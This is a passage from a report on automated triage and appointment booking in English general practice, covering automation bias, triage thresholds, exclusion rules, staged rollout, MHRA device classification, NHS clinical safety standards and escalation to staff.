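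The review improved quality much less. The reviewers thought that about 40 per cent of the sections they read needed a clinically important edit. In 93 per cent of cases their edits did not improve g-AMIE's diagnoses, and in 22 per cent the edits made them worse. The graders judged that the reviewer had not edited the message appropriately in 43 per cent of cases. Reviewers did correct details that g-AMIE had made up, and their edits improved its follow-up advice. They found the work hard, and Vedadi and colleagues suspect this was partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

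These reviewers had no training in the task and could not ask the patient questions themselves, so a practice might get better results. The graders may also have understood the purpose of the notes differently. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs its authors, but the weak effect of the edits does not help the paper's case for this kind of oversight.

The study also casts some doubt on the two-minute estimate. Checking a booking is a smaller job than approving a diagnosis and a treatment plan, but if reviewing a written consultation takes 60 per cent as long as holding one, a practice that allows two minutes per request may get only a cursory check.

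### Automation bias

The g-AMIE reviewers sometimes made good work worse. The more familiar danger is automation bias, or accepting a machine's proposal too readily. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, a series of 21 fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The clinicians accepted half of the wrong ones and rejected 16 per cent of the correct ones.

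They did this even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and lost points for accepting a wrong answer. On average they reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, so some of them presumably had doubts and accepted anyway. We can't estimate from this experiment how often this happens in real practices, because the participants came from a paid online panel that didn't verify their professional status, and most were nurses judging diagnoses.

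Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

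Radiologists have the image in front of them, but the person checking a booking may have only a summary that the software wrote from questions it chose, and often can't test that summary without phoning the patient. This is a problem because people defer to a machine more when its output is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education. The article adds that showing the reasons for a proposal does not consistently help, and can increase trust in a wrong one.

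However, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors were not just copying what the chatbot gave them. But those doctors held the consultation themselves and could form their own view of the patient, whereas someone approving bookings at two minutes each never meets the patient.

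*AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) suggests an "override required" prompt for high-risk borderline cases, which would presumably make it harder for reviewers to click straight through them. Hiding the software's rating until reviewers have entered their own would be stricter. It would remove the bias towards the software's rating, but staff would then be doing the triage themselves and would lose most of the time saved.

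### Where to set the threshold

How much a reviewer can add also depends on how many errors the software makes and where they end up. Two measures describe these errors: sensitivity, the share of truly urgent requests that the software rates as urgent, and specificity, the share of non-urgent requests that it rates as non-urgent.

urgent requests missed = urgent requests × (1 − sensitivity)

others rated urgent = non-urgent requests × (1 − specificity)

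In 1,000 requests of which 30 are urgent, software with 95 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity misses 1.5 urgent requests on average and wrongly rates 97 others as urgent. Its makers could lower the threshold for an urgent rating, which raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. With 99 per cent sensitivity and 75 per cent specificity, the software misses 0.3 urgent requests on average but wrongly rates about 243 others as urgent. It therefore raises about 120 more false alarms for each extra urgent request it catches.

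Both settings are more favorable than the published results. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found only four studies of triage tools used by real primary care patients, all of tools with fixed rules. Three of the studies reported both measures, and the table applies their results to the same 1,000 requests.

| Software | Sensitivity | Specificity | Urgent requests missed | Others rated urgent |
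|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, first threshold | 95% | 90% | 1.5 | 97 |
| Example, lower threshold | 99% | 75% | 0.3 | 243 |
| American COVID-19 tool | 87.5% | 76.2% | 3.8 | 231 |
| Dutch out-of-hours app | 84% | 74% | 4.8 | 252 |
| Finnish symptom checker | 62.6% | 69.2% | 11.2 | 299 |

The last three rows are only a rough guide, because each study defined urgency differently. The American study had only 16 urgent patients, defined as those who went to an emergency department within 48 hours. In the fourth study, from Canada, a prototype caught all ten emergencies, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could still be about 70 per cent.

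Whether the lower threshold is safer depends partly on how many urgent appointments the practice has. At 300 requests a day, the first threshold produces about 38 urgent ratings and the lower one about 82. If the practice keeps 60 same-day slots and fills them in order of arrival, the lower threshold would leave about 22 patients a day without a slot. A fallback rule would handle them, and about two of them would be truly urgent. With the first threshold, everyone rated urgent gets a slot, but the software misses about one urgent request every two days. The lower threshold could still be the better choice if the fallback rule gets those 22 patients to a clinician quickly, because nobody is looking for the patients the software misses. A practice should check how many same-day slots it has before lowering the threshold.

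At the first threshold, all the missed urgent requests are among the 875 or so that the software rated non-urgent, so having staff review only the requests rated urgent would stop none of these errors. A reviewer would have to read about 580 requests rated non-urgent, which takes 19 hours, for each missed urgent one. If she accepted half of the wrong ratings, as the clinicians in Choudhury's experiment did, stopping one error would take 39 hours. She might do worse, because those clinicians knew that the AI was often wrong, whereas she would go for days without seeing a mistake. It makes more sense to give her a smaller set of requests whose ratings are more likely to be wrong.

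### Requests to keep for staff

Exclusion rules are one way to decide which requests need review. They send a request to staff because of who the patient is or what the request contains, even when the software rates it as routine.

Young children are an obvious group to exclude from booking without review, since they can deteriorate quickly and somebody else has to describe their symptoms. Pregnant patients are another, because pregnancy changes what ordinary complaints may mean. A headache and swollen hands in the eighth month can be signs of pre-eclampsia, which is dangerous for mother and baby. Both exclusions have some published support, mostly because studies have left these patients out and so have not shown that the software is safe for them. *Supporting primary care through symptom checking artificial intelligence*, a study in Italian general practices, enrolled only adults and excluded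 pregnant women, so it did not test how the software handles either group. The Swedish test by Ilicki and colleagues also provides direct evidence for excluding children, since two of the four cases that the software under-triaged were children with possible signs of diabetes.

New symptoms in frail patients deserve human review because serious illness can look mild in these patients. An 85-year-old with pneumonia may have no cough or fever and report only a fall and feeling muddled. In their article on AI triage, Alamoudi and colleagues write that older adults are often underrepresented in the data used to develop these systems. They add that symptom checkers and clinicians frequently disagree about patients with several illnesses and people using a second language, which would justify also reviewing requests from patients who need an interpreter. But in their systematic review, they found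 that none of the four real-world studies had compared accuracy by age, ethnicity or any other patient characteristic. The software may do no worse for frail patients than for anyone else, so excluding them from automatic booking is a precaution.

The arguments for the other exclusions come from clinical reasoning, and none of the triage studies described so far tested them:

- Repeat contacts for the same problem. Three requests about a cough in six weeks may each look routine, but together they suggest that someone has missed the cause.
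- Safeguarding concerns, meaning possible abuse or neglect. A woman may be filling in the form while the partner who hurts her watches, and the confirmation may go to a phone that he reads.
- Free text that contradicts the structured answers. A man ticks "mild" for his headache and then types that it is the worst of his life.

Some of these rules are much easier to apply than others. The identity check can supply the patient's age, and one question can establish whether the patient is pregnant. The software needs the patient's earlier requests to recognise a repeat contact, and the medical record to identify frailty or a past safeguarding concern. It has to interpret the free text to detect a contradiction, and software that could do this well might have rated the headache correctly.

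Exclusions also reduce the time that automation saves. If they cover a quarter of requests, staff have 75 a day to read, which takes two and a half hours. The practice has to record each exclusion as a risk control in its hazard log and arrange for someone to deal with the excluded requests.

### A staged start

A practice can't know before it starts whether its threshold and exclusions are good enough. GP Triage says that onboarding typically takes one to four weeks and includes live testing with designated test patients. This testing can show that an urgent rating leads to an urgent slot, but not that the software recognises an urgent problem when a real patient describes it badly.

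Utah has moved more slowly with a different task, letting software from a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians check the software's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. Medical Economics (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which physicians review the first 250 decisions in each class of drug. If the software only had to pass once, it could qualify on blood pressure tablets and then renew antidepressants. After five months the pilot was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company's physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals the software recommended. Without their review, roughly one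 in eleven of those renewals would have gone ahead against a doctor's judgement, and renewing a prescription is easier than triage because a doctor has already made the diagnosis.

A sensible first step towards automatic booking is to run the software in the background, with its ratings having no effect, as the PATCHS accuracy project plans to do. A clinician who can't see the ratings decides which requests were urgent, and the practice counts how many of those the software missed.

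A reasonable criterion for moving on would be that the software misses no more than four of 300 urgent requests. Software with 99 per cent sensitivity would pass about four times in five, while software with 95 per cent sensitivity would pass less than once in a thousand. Demanding no misses would be a mistake, because even the better software would fail 19 times out of 20. If a practice receives 300 requests a day and 3 per cent are urgent, it sees nine urgent requests a day and needs nearly seven weeks to reach 300. A small practice would need months, but it could pool its results with neighbours running the same version.

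The second step is review before booking, in which the software proposes real appointments and staff approve them. This tests things that silent running can't, such as whether the practice has mapped each result to a clinic with free slots. A low rate of changes to the proposals isn't enough reason to move on, because it may mean that the software is good or that automation bias has led reviewers to stop reading. A second clinician should rate a random sample of requests without seeing the software's proposal or the reviewer's decision. The practice could let the software book a type of request without prior review after four weeks in which neither clinician found a booking that was too late for the patient's problem.

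Automatic booking then begins with a narrow group. Utah similarly limited its pilot to what the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* calls "routine, guideline-based prescription renewals". A general practice might start with adults under 65 who meet none of the exclusions and whose problems can usually wait a week without harm, such as a contraceptive pill check or a long-standing skin complaint. It would add another type of request only after that type had passed the same tests and audits had found no urgent requests among those already booked automatically. If an audit found one, requests of that type would go back to review before booking until the practice and the supplier knew why the software had missed it.

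## Device approval and the clinical safety case

Two sets of checks should come before a staged start, which tests the software on one practice's patients and diary. Medical device law sets out what a manufacturer must show before selling the software. Two NHS safety standards also require the manufacturer, and then the practice, to record how the system could harm someone and what they have done to prevent it. Automatic booking fits device law awkwardly because the MHRA's test for symptom checkers mostly concerns the information software gives people, while the danger here comes mostly from how the software books appointments.

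### When triage software is a medical device

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Great Britain. Software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The manufacturer declares this intended purpose in writing, and the declaration largely determines whether the product is a device and which risk class it belongs to. From lowest to highest risk, the classes are I, IIa, IIb and III.

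The MHRA's guidance *Medical device stand-alone software including apps (including IVDMDs)* covers symptom checkers, in which members of the public enter their symptoms and an algorithm matches those symptoms with conditions. Such a program may be a medical device if it narrows down the possible conditions, estimates how likely each one is or filters them by severity, but it is unlikely to be one if it only tells people where to go, such as to their GP or an emergency department.

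A symptom checker that counts as a medical device is in Class I unless it "allows direct diagnosis", which puts it in Class IIa. It does so if it provides a diagnosis by itself or gives decisive information for making one, or if the manufacturer claims it can do or support a clinician's diagnostic work. For lay users, an indicative diagnosis may be enough. The MHRA includes "triage" in a list of indicative words beside the test, but the list also includes "health information", so the word alone is weak evidence of a checker's class.

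The test suits a website that a worried person reads at home, but gives odd results for automatic booking. A website would probably be Class IIa if it told the woman with heartburn that she probably has acid reflux and has a 2 per cent chance of angina, then left her to decide whether to ring the practice. A booking program that names no conditions and gives her an appointment next Thursday has made that decision for her, yet its manufacturer could argue for Class I, or even claim that the program only directs patients to care. The second claim looks weak because the program had to judge how serious her symptoms were before choosing Thursday, but the argument for Class I is harder to dismiss.

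NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025), a report on the South East region, classifies triage and routing tools more strictly, as "likely IIa", because they determine how urgent a request is and where the patient goes. This classification is a regional team's working assumption and does not bind the MHRA, but it suits automatic booking better than the symptom checker test because it is based on what the software decides.

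### What the class changes

The manufacturer of a low-risk device declares for itself that the device meets the regulations. For medium-risk and high-risk devices, an independent organisation called an Approved Body first examines the clinical evidence, the risk management, the quality system and the instructions for use, as the MHRA explains in *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025). The manufacturer can register the device and sell it only after this examination.

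Manufacturers of Class I devices register them too, so "registered with the MHRA" on a sales page does not mean that anyone outside the company has examined the product. These manufacturers also have to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents, but nobody independent has to read their evidence before patients use the software. An Approved Body assessing a product for automatic booking could ask how often it under-triages when no one checks its ratings, whereas a Class I manufacturer has to think of that question and judge the answer itself.

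### Removing the judgement that an intended purpose assumes

PATCHS AI Triage, the add-on that flags urgent requests for staff, has been registered with the MHRA as a Class I device since October 2021. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence triage in online consultations* (Brown, Peek and Kontopantelis, 2024), the analysis plan for the 40-practice study, says the add-on is intended to help patients and staff make triage decisions, "not to replace human judgment". About 200 practices had it switched on when the plan was written, and each had to complete specific training first.

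Suppose one of those practices connects the flags to its appointment diary, so that every request without a flag gets a routine slot. The code hasn't changed, but the manufacturer declared the software suitable for use alongside staff who read the requests, and the practice has removed those staff from the process. A low-risk class is now harder to defend, because an emergency that the software misses waits until the routine appointment, whereas before a person would eventually have read the request.

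The practice would be using the device outside its intended purpose (off-label) and could not rely on the manufacturer's declaration. The 40-practice study would not provide evidence for this use, because Brown and colleagues have committed to keeping the software within its intended purpose throughout. The practice would need its own evidence or would have to persuade the manufacturer to declare a new purpose, which might put the device in a higher class and require an outside assessment.

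The MHRA has started to examine how a product's functions, its connections to other systems and its use in practice can change its scope and class. *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes a workshop on this question, part of the agency's programme for testing AI devices. One of the products considered was TORTUS, a note-writing tool that its manufacturer had declared Class I.

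A practice that lets GP Triage book patients automatically is using it as its manufacturer intends. The manufacturer says that the questioning module is certified as Class IIb, through the partner company that supplies it. That is a higher class than the MHRA's symptom checker test would require, and probably reflects the European rules, which classify software by how much harm a wrong decision based on it could do. It should also mean that an independent body has examined the module, which is an advantage over a self-declared product.

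The company cites MHRA guidance and independent regulatory advice for its view that the booking layer is not a device. This view has some merit, because finding a free slot involves no diagnosis and the MHRA describes automated appointment scheduling as an administrative use of AI. But the practice's slot settings can delay a patient whom the module has rated correctly, and an assessor who examined only the module would not have seen those settings.

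The module has its own intended purpose, which a buyer should ask to read. It may cover recommendations that take effect before anyone has seen them, or only those that a patient or clinician considers first. If it covers only the latter, the supplier's booking layer has removed a step that the intended purpose relies on. In the imaginary PATCHS example, the practice removed that step. GP Triage promises that no AI feature operates "without clinical visibility or governance", but a request can be visible without anyone having read it.

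### The two NHS safety standards

The NHS safety standards cover more health IT products than device law does. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts it into use, in this case the practice. As NHS England describes it, DCB0129 requires a hazard log and a clinical safety case for any health IT product that could contribute to patient harm. Software that files hospital letters isn't a device, for example, but its manufacturer still has to meet the standard. GP Triage's booking layer therefore needs a safety case even if the company is right about its status in device law.

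Respondents to a government consultation asked for device requirements that matched the DCB standards more closely. The government declined, saying in *Software as a Medical Device* (2022) that this would risk taking the UK away from international rules, but it promised to align the two where possible through guidance. A manufacturer of triage software still has to satisfy both, and can have complete paperwork for one and none for the other.

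Under both standards, a clinical safety officer is responsible for this work. The officer is a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk management. They lead the search for hazards, judge whether the controls are adequate and approve the safety case. The manufacturer has one, and the practice needs one too. Most small practices will not have a doctor or nurse with this training, so they may have to share an officer with neighbouring practices.

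The hazard log is a working list that records each hazard, its possible causes, its effect on a patient, the risk before any controls, the controls and who is responsible for them, and the remaining risk. The clinical safety case draws on the log to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. It describes the system and how people will use it, how the team looked for hazards, and the evidence that the controls work. For automatic booking, the description must state plainly that no one reads the request first. A safety case that lists "clinician reviews request" as a control does not support use in a practice that has switched the review off.

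GP Triage claims compliance with DCB0129 and DCB0160 and offers purchasers its safety case and hazard log on request. It can meet DCB0129 by itself but can only help with DCB0160, because that assessment depends on the practice's own slots, fallback rules, staffing and patients. A practice that relies on the supplier's claim for both standards may go live without a safety case of its own.

A practice that uses scheduling software without completing a DCB0160 assessment may be liable for the omission. In June 2025 NHS England warned practices that some were using AI note-taking tools that did not meet the requirements. It told them to complete the assessment before use and said the organisation using the tool would be liable for non-compliance. The warning did not concern triage, but a practice would be unwise to expect more lenient treatment for software that decides when patients are seen.

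GP Triage's 2026 documents still refer to both standards by these numbers. When buying a system, a practice should check the current version of each standard and ask which version the supplier's safety case follows.

### One hazard worked through

In a hypothetical case, a woman has heartburn that comes on when she climbs the stairs. A hazard log would list her case as something like "cardiac chest pain, described by the patient as indigestion, booked as routine".

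A patient with angina could be given a routine appointment for several reasons. She calls the pain heartburn because she believes it is. The software then asks its indigestion questions, which may not include one about exertion, or it asks about exertion but gives the answer too little weight. The practice's settings turn a routine rating into an appointment a week away, and the confirmation message may tell her to seek help for "chest pain", which she doesn't think she has. Her angina then goes untreated for a week, during which she could have a heart attack and die.

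A practice that receives 300 requests a day handles about 75,000 in a year of 250 working days. Suppose 750 of them concern indigestion, 15 of those patients have a heart problem, and without specific controls the software books six of the 15 as routine. If one in 20 patients booked this way comes to serious harm while waiting, the practice can expect 0.3 cases a year, or about one every three years.

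Safety teams usually turn such an estimate into a score. A grid widely used in the NHS has five levels of severity and five of likelihood, with a rating from 1 to 5 for each combination. The death of one patient counts as "major" severity, which combined with a "medium" likelihood is rated 3, so the team should reduce the risk and may accept it only if further reduction is impractical.

The table adds the controls one at a time. The question about exertion catches four of the six patients. The message then prompts half of those who get worse to call for help in time, and phone calls find three-quarters of the patients still missed.

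| Control added | Responsible | Evidence that it works | Serious harm expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | One case in 3 years |
| Software asks about exertion, breathlessness and pain spreading to the arm or jaw | Manufacturer | Lay testers act out cases in their own words; a background run on real requests | One in 10 years |
| Message tells patients with "indigestion" which symptoms mean they should call 999 | Manufacturer and practice | Staff phone a sample of patients next day and ask what would make them call | One in 20 years |
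| A clinician phones every adult with new indigestion before booking | Practice | A second clinician repeats a sample of calls without seeing the first result | One in 80 years |

The evidence column is the easiest one for teams to fill in wrongly. A screenshot shows that the software contains a question about exertion, and a delivery log shows that the message went out, but neither shows that a frightened or distracted person understood the question or the message. Several testers should attempt each case, because the pattern of failures helps locate the fault. A gap in the medical content will cause nearly all of them to get the wrong result, as it did in the Swedish test. If only one tester in seven gets the wrong result, the wording is more likely to be at fault.

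The first two controls cut the expected harm to about a sixth, but they may not change the risk rating. A team that now calls the likelihood "low" still gets a rating of 3. The team may be tempted to call it "very low", which would lower the rating to 2 and avoid the need for further justification. If the rating stays at 3, the team has to argue that it can't practically do more. It plainly can, because only three patients a day have new indigestion, and phoning each of them for six minutes would take a clinician 18 minutes. This entry in the hazard log is therefore a reason for the practice to keep indigestion out of automatic booking, at least until it has better evidence about the software's questions.

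The score also depends on how many practices are counted. One case in 20 years looks remote to a single practice, but a manufacturer that supplies 100 such practices should expect five cases a year. Its safety officer can't honestly call that unlikely, and is better placed than any one practice to notice that the cases are alike.

### What suppliers in the South East reported

The South East report is the nearest thing to a survey of how well practices and suppliers follow these rules. In mid-2025 Redmoor Health, a company acting for NHS England's regional team, sent questions to 46 suppliers, but not to practices, and got information about roughly 60 per cent of the suppliers' products. The suppliers reported AI triage and routing tools in 136 practices. That is about a fifth of the region's practices if there are 650, the figure in the report's introduction, or about a sixth if there are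 780, the total in a later table.

The table below lists the triage products for which NHS England published compliance information.

| Triage product | South East practices | DCB0129 | Device status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anima | 93 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Klinik Access | 25 | Not confirmed | Registered, class not given |
| InTouchNow | 17 | Confirmed | Class I in progress |
| PATCHS | 1 | Confirmed | Registered, class not given |
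| eConsult | 0 | Not confirmed | Class I |
| Blinx PACO | 0 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Auxilis Jackie | 0 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

No supplier reported Class IIa, which NHS England considers the likely class for these tools. Products without confirmed DCB0129 compliance account for 118 of the 136 practices. Some of these gaps are probably due to poorly completed forms. Anima gave a general yes for its triage tool, but the entry for letter filing on the same platform records DCB0129 compliance and Class I. If that entry also covers triage, the number of practices falls from 118 to 25. The classification problem would remain, because Class I is the only class any of these manufacturers is known to claim.

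The results include neither of the products sold for automatic booking, because Rapid Health did not respond and GP Triage was not on the list of suppliers. The survey also can't show how many practices had written the safety case that DCB0160 requires of them. NHS England says that practices and local groups of practices buy these tools independently and are individually responsible for clinical safety, and that the regional boards that plan NHS services had not commissioned any of the products. A practice that skips the assessment may therefore have nobody above it to notice before an inspector asks for the document.

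### Reform of device law

The government has known for years that its device classes fit software badly. In its 2022 consultation response, it planned to adopt a classification from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which 82 per cent of the 189 respondents to that question supported. The forum's scheme classifies software by how serious the patient's condition is and whether the software informs care, drives it, or itself diagnoses or treats. A triage tool open to everyone will eventually have to assess someone having a heart attack, so it would probably be placed well above the lowest category.

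Four years later, an independent commission set up by the MHRA also recommended a new classification system. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* appeared on 10 September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the Commission's finding that the risks and benefits to patients are poorly understood because manufacturers declare so many AI products to be Class I, and that some of these products may need more than self-registration before anyone uses them. It also lists fines for manufacturers that break the rules among the proposals.

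The proposal for "function-based regulation" could matter just as much for automatic booking. It would concentrate oversight on the medical functions within a product that does several things. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, the response from the technology trade body techUK, describes the proposal and reports that the Commission wants clarity on when administrative tools are not devices. Regulators could use this approach to confirm GP Triage's division, in which the questions are regulated and the diary is not. They could instead decide that choosing how long a sick person waits is a medical function, whichever part of the software does it. The second reading seems right to me in substance, though suppliers will have good commercial reasons to prefer the first.

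Official views on such boundaries can change quickly. In June 2025 NHS England said every AI tool that summarises consultations must be registered as at least Class I. By September 2026, HTN reports, the MHRA had published guidance under which some tools intended only to transcribe and summarise are not devices. The Commission's Recommendation 42, described in Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, would let manufacturers get early written feedback from the MHRA on their product's class. That feedback would be more useful to a buyer than advice the supplier had commissioned.

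Neither HTN's summary nor the MHRA's announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), mentions a recommendation specifically about software that acts before a person has checked its decision. The announcement does make "meaningful human oversight" a condition of public support, and Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* lists keeping human oversight among the main findings from the 761 responses to the Commission's call for evidence. It is unclear whether an audit a week after the booking would count as meaningful oversight.

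The most relevant proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would first work under close supervision and tight limits, and its manufacturer would get fuller authorisation after the model had performed safely in real use. For automatic booking, the supervised stage could involve reviewing bookings before they are made, with a regulator rather than the practice deciding when that stage ends. The announcement describes this process for new models but does not specify whether products already on sale would have to go through it.

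The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026). Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that acceptance does not change the law by itself, although the MHRA has made modernising the framework for AI devices the first of its ten priorities. A health bill would go further by allowing a licensing system in which the MHRA could assess devices itself instead of relying on Approved Bodies. Later regulations would set out the details, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

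Recommendation 28 calls for contracts that set out which risk controls the manufacturer and the healthcare provider must each deliver. Practices can adopt this recommendation without waiting for Parliament. A practice buying automatic booking software could ask for such a contract, along with a written statement that the software's intended purpose covers bookings that nobody has reviewed. It could treat a supplier's refusal as a warning sign.

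## Escalation from the software to a person

Many entries in a hazard log for automatic booking will rely on the same control, in which the software hands a difficult case to a member of staff. GP Triage says its safety documents describe the "handover points to clinicians", and a buyer should read that part closely. Showing a case on a dashboard only starts the escalation, which is complete when a particular person has accepted the case and either dealt with it or confirmed that another service is looking after the patient.

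### How soon someone must act

Under NHS England's *Changes to the GP Contract in 2026/27*, GP practices in England must deal with clinically urgent requests on the same day and tell everyone else by the end of the next working day how and when they will handle the problem. The practice decides which requests are urgent, and the BMA's *GP contract changes England 2026/27* describes this as the clinical judgement of a GP or another appropriately trained professional. If automatic booking software wrongly rates an urgent request as routine, nobody has judged it urgent, so the same-day duty may never start.

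A same-day response can also be far too late. A practice that receives an urgent request at 8.05 can phone the patient at six in the evening and still meet the contract, so practices need shorter limits of their own. The table gives suggested limits for opening hours.

| What triggers it | Who receives it | Time limit | What the patient hears meanwhile | How the practice knows it is complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
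| Red flag for an emergency | Duty clinician | 5 minutes | Call 999 now; we will also ring you | A clinician has spoken to the patient, or the ambulance service or hospital confirms it has them |
| Uncertain or unfinished assessment | Duty clinician | 1 hour | You have no appointment yet; we will ring by a stated time | A person has rated the request and recorded what happens next |
| No suitable slot | Duty clinician | 30 minutes if urgent, otherwise the same day | As above, with symptoms that mean calling sooner | The patient has an appointment or has had treatment or advice |
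| Patient disagrees or gets worse | Receptionist, then duty clinician | At once by phone or at the desk, 30 minutes online | Keep your appointment while we look again | A clinician has read the old and new requests together |
| Patient cannot use the software | Receptionist | During the call or visit | You can ask by phone or in person | The patient leaves or hangs up knowing the next step |
| System failure | Practice manager and duty clinician | 15 minutes to start the manual procedure | Phone or come in if it is urgent | Staff have matched every request from the failure to an outcome |

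GP Triage keeps an audit trail of what staff do with each case. The company's service definition mentions automated alerts for platform faults, but none for requests left unopened too long. The company also advises against using the dashboard on a mobile device for clinical work, so a duty doctor on a home visit could miss a new case. For emergencies, a practice needs an alarm that someone at a desk will notice, and a second person who gets the case if the first hasn't accepted it in time.

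### Telling a patient to call 999

When a patient's answer suggests an emergency, online forms commonly respond with advice. eConsult, whose online consultation tool many practices use, says its system shows a message telling the patient to call 999 or go to an emergency department. The advice is right, but it leaves the patient as the only person who has to act. A woman with chest pain may not want to leave her children, or she may decide to wait if the pain eases.

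False alarms make advice to seek emergency help easier to ignore. In *Challenges to quality in contemporary, hybrid general practice*, Payne, Dakin and colleagues (2024) followed 12 practices in England, Scotland and Wales for 28 months. They found that some cautious algorithms classified patients as emergencies when the patients knew they were not, which could lead to a mistaken instruction to dial 999.

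Patients can also change their answers. One GP claims, in a comment under Pulse's *Patients reporting life-threatening conditions through online tools, GPs warn*, that patients have worked out which pain scores lead a form to direct them to 999, and enter lower ones. This is only one doctor's account, but changed answers are a greater risk in automatic booking than where staff read every form. A man who changes his pain score from eight to six might get a routine appointment without anyone seeing the eight. The software should keep the first answer and send both to the duty clinician.

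Receptionists must meet a stricter standard. Practice Nurse, a professional journal, says that a receptionist who learns of certain key symptoms should ring for an ambulance rather than book a call or an appointment. Practice365's *Telephone Signposting Toolkit*, one practice's instructions for reception staff, has callers with symptoms of a heart attack phone 999 themselves, or a colleague phone for them if they can't. A receptionist can hear when a caller is too breathless or confused to phone. Software can partly make up for not hearing the caller by asking whether the patient has called 999, where they are and whether anyone is with them, and by alerting staff whatever the reply.

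If the patient does not act, the duty clinician can phone to ask why. If nobody answers, the clinician can try another number on the record, taking care not to reveal private details to a relative, and can then ask the ambulance service to go to the patient's address. Payne and colleagues found that practices sometimes cancelled patients' requests after two failed call-backs, and that some calls came while the patient was teaching a class or driving a bus. Two missed calls might justify closing a request about a sick note, but when a patient doesn't answer after a red flag, the practice should do more to reach them, and only a clinician should be able to close the case.

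No one responds to alerts at night unless the practice has arranged for another service to receive them. Otherwise, staff must wait until first thing in the morning to phone everyone who saw a 999 message after closing time.

### Unfinished forms and misfiled symptoms

Shaw and colleagues note that patients face illogical question sequences and forms that time out. Someone who ticks "short of breath" and gives up three questions later has entered important information but may never have pressed "submit". A sensible rule would send any abandoned form with a worrying answer to the duty clinician, provided the software tells patients at the start that staff may see partial answers.

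Other patients finish a form but choose the wrong one. A GP in Norfolk told Pulse about a patient who used a change-of-address form on a Monday morning to report that they had been vomiting blood all weekend. A man who could not breathe properly used a form for non-urgent conditions. The GP said the man could have waited behind 70 other forms if staff had not been looking at each one as it arrived.

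GP Triage sends administrative requests straight to office staff, so a symptom typed into one could bypass the clinical questions. Software can search free text for warning words. eConsult's co-founder, commenting under the same article, wrote that his company's product already did this for suicide and self-harm and would soon cover hundreds more words and phrases. He wrote that it then directs the patient to an urgent service, which is again advice rather than a handover. Office staff also need an instruction to interrupt the duty clinician if an administrative request mentions a symptom.

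### When no slot is free

Of the three fallback rules that GP Triage suggests, the duty list is the safest because the practice keeps the case, along with the answers and the urgency rating. But in the earlier example of a practice that lowered its threshold and ran out of same-day slots, 22 patients a day would go on the list, which would take a clinician 2 hours 12 minutes at six minutes per patient. If the rota doesn't include this time, patients will wait on the list much as they used to wait in the inbox. The list should also put the most urgent cases at the top, regardless of when they arrived.

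Asking an urgent patient to phone can undo the triage, because the practice may then treat them like any other caller. Suppose the software rates a woman's request as urgent at 8.10 on a Monday, finds no slot and tells her to call. Thirty people are ahead of her, and two receptionists each take three minutes per call, so she waits 45 minutes. If the receptionist can't see the rating, the patient has to explain her symptoms again to someone with less time and perhaps no clinical training, who may tell her that the appointments have gone. She might not reach a receptionist at all, since Payne and colleagues report that some phone systems cut callers off after a fixed wait.

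*Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), describes a similar loop. A father came home from a night shift to find his son unwell. He could not get through to the practice by phone, and the online tool had closed. At 9.30 he walked in, and the receptionist first redirected him to the online tool, then told him to call 111 because no appointments were left.

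Current rules should prevent much of this. Practices may not cap online requests during core hours (8am to 6.30pm on weekdays), and NHS England says that 111 is not a suitable alternative to the practice during those hours. Practices also may not ask patients to call back on another day. A rule that directs patients to phone the practice seems to be allowed while the practice is open, but a patient who gets that instruction at 7pm has to wait until another day to call. A practice that uses this rule should at least switch it off at closing time, but it would be better for the practice to phone the patient.

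Diverting a patient to another service is appropriate when that service can treat the problem. A full diary is not a reason to send a patient with a chest infection to a physiotherapist. Payne and colleagues found that some algorithms sent patients to pharmacies or opticians that could not meet their needs. If a pharmacist turns the patient away, the patient has to submit a new request, unless the practice keeps the original one open until the pharmacist accepts the case.

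### Patients who disagree, get worse or cannot use the form

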